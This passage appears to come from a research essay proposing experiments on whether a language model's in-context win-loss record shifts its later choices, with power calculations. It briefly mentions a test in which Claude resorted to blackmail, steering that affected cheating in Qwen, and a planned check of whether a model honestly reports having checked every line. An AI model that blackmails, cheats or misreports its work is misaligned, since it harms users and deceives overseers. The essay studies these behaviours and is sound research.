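In Zheng's data, the models also bought the stock more often when they had earned more so far, which hints that rewards themselves may affect later choices. This is hard to interpret, because a good stock both produces higher earnings and gives the model a better reason to buy. Adjusting for the stated probability helps only if that number fully captures what the model has inferred. The models were also deciding whether to buy the same stock that had produced some of their earnings, so the result can't show a shift on an unrelated task.

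In a separate experiment, Zheng trained copies of GPT-4o-mini on fictional restaurant reviews. The copy trained on positive reviews bought the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the copy trained on negative ones. As in the coding experiment, where Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen to prefer certain words, changing the model's weights affected its behaviour on an unrelated subject. This doesn't show that rewards in the context can have the same effect.

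### Moods, beliefs and role-play

In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) asks whether the internal signals researchers have found in language models work like pleasant and unpleasant states. He sets consciousness aside and considers only what the signals do. His main targets are the emotion directions of Sofroniew and colleagues, the functional welfare axis of Han and colleagues, and the measurements in *AI Wellbeing*. He accepts that these signals vary in strength, have a positive and a negative end, and respond fairly systematically to events.

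Williams argues that several other kinds of state would also fit this description:

- **Belief.** A calm chess player can judge that a game is going badly without feeling bad about it.
- **Preference.** A model could be inclined to pursue some outcomes over others without being in a good or bad state. Williams cites work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction that tracked how much Gemma 3 27B preferred a task. Steering along it changed which task the model chose, although the same method had no effect in a larger Qwen model.
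- **Role-play.** An actor keeps track of a character's pain without being in pain. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude used the same emotion directions for itself, for users and for fictional characters.

To tell these apart, Williams looks for effects that moods typically have on thinking. In people and animals, a bad mood draws attention to threats, makes bad memories easier to recall, makes ambiguous cues seem worse, and makes losses matter more. None of the three studies tested whether its signal had any of these effects. They measured other behaviour, but the results don't always fit a simple scale from good to bad. For example, in a test by Sofroniew and colleagues, steering Claude towards either "happy" or "sad" made it less likely to resort to blackmail.

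One of Williams's proposed tests adapts an animal experiment. Researchers train an animal to approach one cue for a reward and stay away from another to avoid a punishment, then show it a cue halfway between the two. Animals in a bad state are often less likely to approach this cue. For a language model, Williams suggests collecting ambiguous items that the model interprets positively about half the time, then steering the model along the proposed signal. He concedes that a positive result could still come from role-play, since the model's training text describes how people in bad moods behave.

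Williams's conclusion about these signals seems right, but a global shift doesn't have to be a mood. If a losing run makes a model play a discouraged character who checks a paragraph carelessly, the user still gets bad work. A belief that things are going badly would also be a bias if it changed the model's choices in a lottery whose odds were in the prompt. Williams anticipates part of this reply and answers that role-play and a real mood-like state would have different triggers and remedies, so the distinction matters even to someone who cares only about safety. That is a good reason to look for the cause of a shift, but researchers can establish that the shift exists first.

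Some results are also hard to explain by beliefs alone, such as the gap between beliefs and choices in Zheng's experiment and the effect of moderate steering on cheating in Qwen. Neither result rules out role-play or a change in preferences, and neither experiment varied the rewards in the context.

### Effects that could pass for a global shift

A long record can affect later answers even if it contains no rewards. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models for yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, after histories in which 90% of the verdicts were the same. These histories changed the chance of a "no" by about 5 percentage points on average, and the effect was about twice as large on items the model was unsure about. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 similarly tended to repeat its previous kind of response, such as a refusal, even when the researchers kept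 the current question the same. A losing record full of the word "no" could therefore make a model turn down a gamble simply through repetition.

Switching tasks can also hurt performance by itself. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) tested 15 task switches within a conversation, and many of them made models significantly worse at the second task. A model that has just lost a game should therefore be compared with one that has just won the same game, not with one that starts from an empty context.

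### A direct experiment

A clean experiment could start with a game with one button. On each round the model presses it and receives a code, K or M, from a random sequence fixed in advance. A key at the top of the context defines one code as a gain of 10 points and the other as a loss of 10. The experimenters swap the two meanings in half the runs. A record with sixteen Ks and four Ms is then a winning run under one key and a losing run under the other, while everything below the key is identical. Gumaan similarly kept a tool call the same and changed only the message after it. A neutral version could define K and M as the colours of a light.

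Because the game has only one button, the model can't look for a better option or take low rewards as a sign that it played badly, and its actions are the same in every condition. After the game, the prompt states that the points are gone and that the next task is unrelated. The model then chooses between a sure payment and a lottery with stated odds. Before the experiment, the researchers adjust the sure payment until the model takes the lottery about half the time, much as Heerema and colleagues balanced the options for people. They should also test some less balanced choices to see how much reward history affects ordinary decisions.

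Other second tasks would show how far a shift in behaviour extends. To measure both care and honesty, researchers could ask the model to check a paragraph with planted errors and then say whether it had checked every line. Williams's ambiguous items would test for pessimistic judgement, this time after real wins and losses instead of steering.

The researchers also need to know whether the model understood the game and whether it mistook its results in the game for evidence about the lottery. They can ask the model, in separate copies of the conversation, how many points it won and how likely the lottery is to pay. Asking in the main conversation would add the answers to the context, where they could influence the model's choice.

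In a further control, the researchers present the same record as another agent's results. The table shows how they could interpret the main patterns.

| Result in the lottery | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same choices after wins and losses | No shift large enough for the experiment to detect |
| Choices and estimates of the odds both change | The model treats the game as evidence about the lottery |
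| Choices change equally for its own and another agent's results | Text about wins and losses affects the model, whoever earned them |
| Choices change more for its own results, with the same estimates of the odds | The model's own reward history causes a global shift |

If another agent's results had an equal effect, this would show that it mattered little whether the model earned the rewards itself. The effect could still come from an internal signal, because some signals in language models don't clearly distinguish the model from other characters.

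The one-button game gives the model no sense of control, which might matter. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) describes a way to test this using pairs of copies of the same model, where one copy's actions affected its rewards and its twin's did not. The two later differed in how they learned a new task. The copies kept only their changed weights from the first stage, so the effect came through those, but the same design would work in context. One copy could choose between buttons, and its twin could receive the first copy's sequence of results whatever it pressed.

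### Dose and fading

The number of wins or losses should range from one to several dozen, with neutral rounds added so that every record has the same length. Temkit found the same effect after 5 earlier verdicts as after 50, and couldn't tell where below 5 it levelled off, so counts below 5 are worth testing. In Chen's experiments, the effect of history levelled off after 2 rounds in some models and was still growing after 10 or 20 in others. A signal that adds up rewards should keep growing as wins or losses accumulate, while one that only reflects whether the run is a losing one should level off early. Moving the last loss to an earlier round would test whether the model responds only to the latest result.

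The researchers can test whether the effect fades by varying the amount of neutral work between the game and the lottery, keeping it the same after wins and losses. People's moods usually fade with time, but a transformer can attend to the old record for as long as it stays in the context. In Chen's betrayal experiment, agents' mood ratings were still at the bottom of the scale after three neutral rounds. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025) reports that traumatic stories raised GPT-4's anxiety scores and that mindfulness exercises lowered them, but not to their original level. Neither result involved choices on an unrelated task.

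A final version of the test would delete the game from the context before the lottery, keep what the model wrote after the game, and reprocess the remaining text from the start. Any shift that remained would have to come from the model's own later words. If the shift disappeared, the model must have been using the record of the game itself. With open-weight models, researchers could also check whether losses moved activity along the functional welfare axis, and whether blocking that movement removed the shift.

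### How many runs it would take

Suppose a losing run leaves the chance of taking the lottery at 50% and a winning run raises it to 55%. The number of runs needed in each condition is

n = [z₁ √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ = 0.50, p₂ = 0.55, and p̄ is their average, 0.525. The value z₁ = 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and z₂ = 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The two terms in the bracket are 1.384 and 0.594, so

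n = (1.384 + 0.594)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,565

or about 1,570 runs per condition. A shift from 50% to 60% would need only about 390, while a shift from 50% to 52% would need about 9,800. With 1,570 runs per condition and no observed difference, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 3.5 percentage points in each direction, so the experiment could rule out larger shifts but not smaller ones.

Showing that the model's own results matter more than another agent's takes more data, because researchers would have to compare the win-loss difference for the model with the win-loss difference for the other agent. If the first difference is 5 points and the second is zero, they need about 3,130 runs in each of the four conditions.

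These figures assume that the runs are independent. Temkit had 8,387 measurements from 63 test items, and he estimated that they were equivalent to about 870 independent ones. Using a new random sequence and a new lottery for every run would avoid most of this loss. The four conditions would then take about 12,500 runs per model at a single dose. An experiment of this size is feasible, since Temkit made 84,088 model calls and Chen made 3.3 million.
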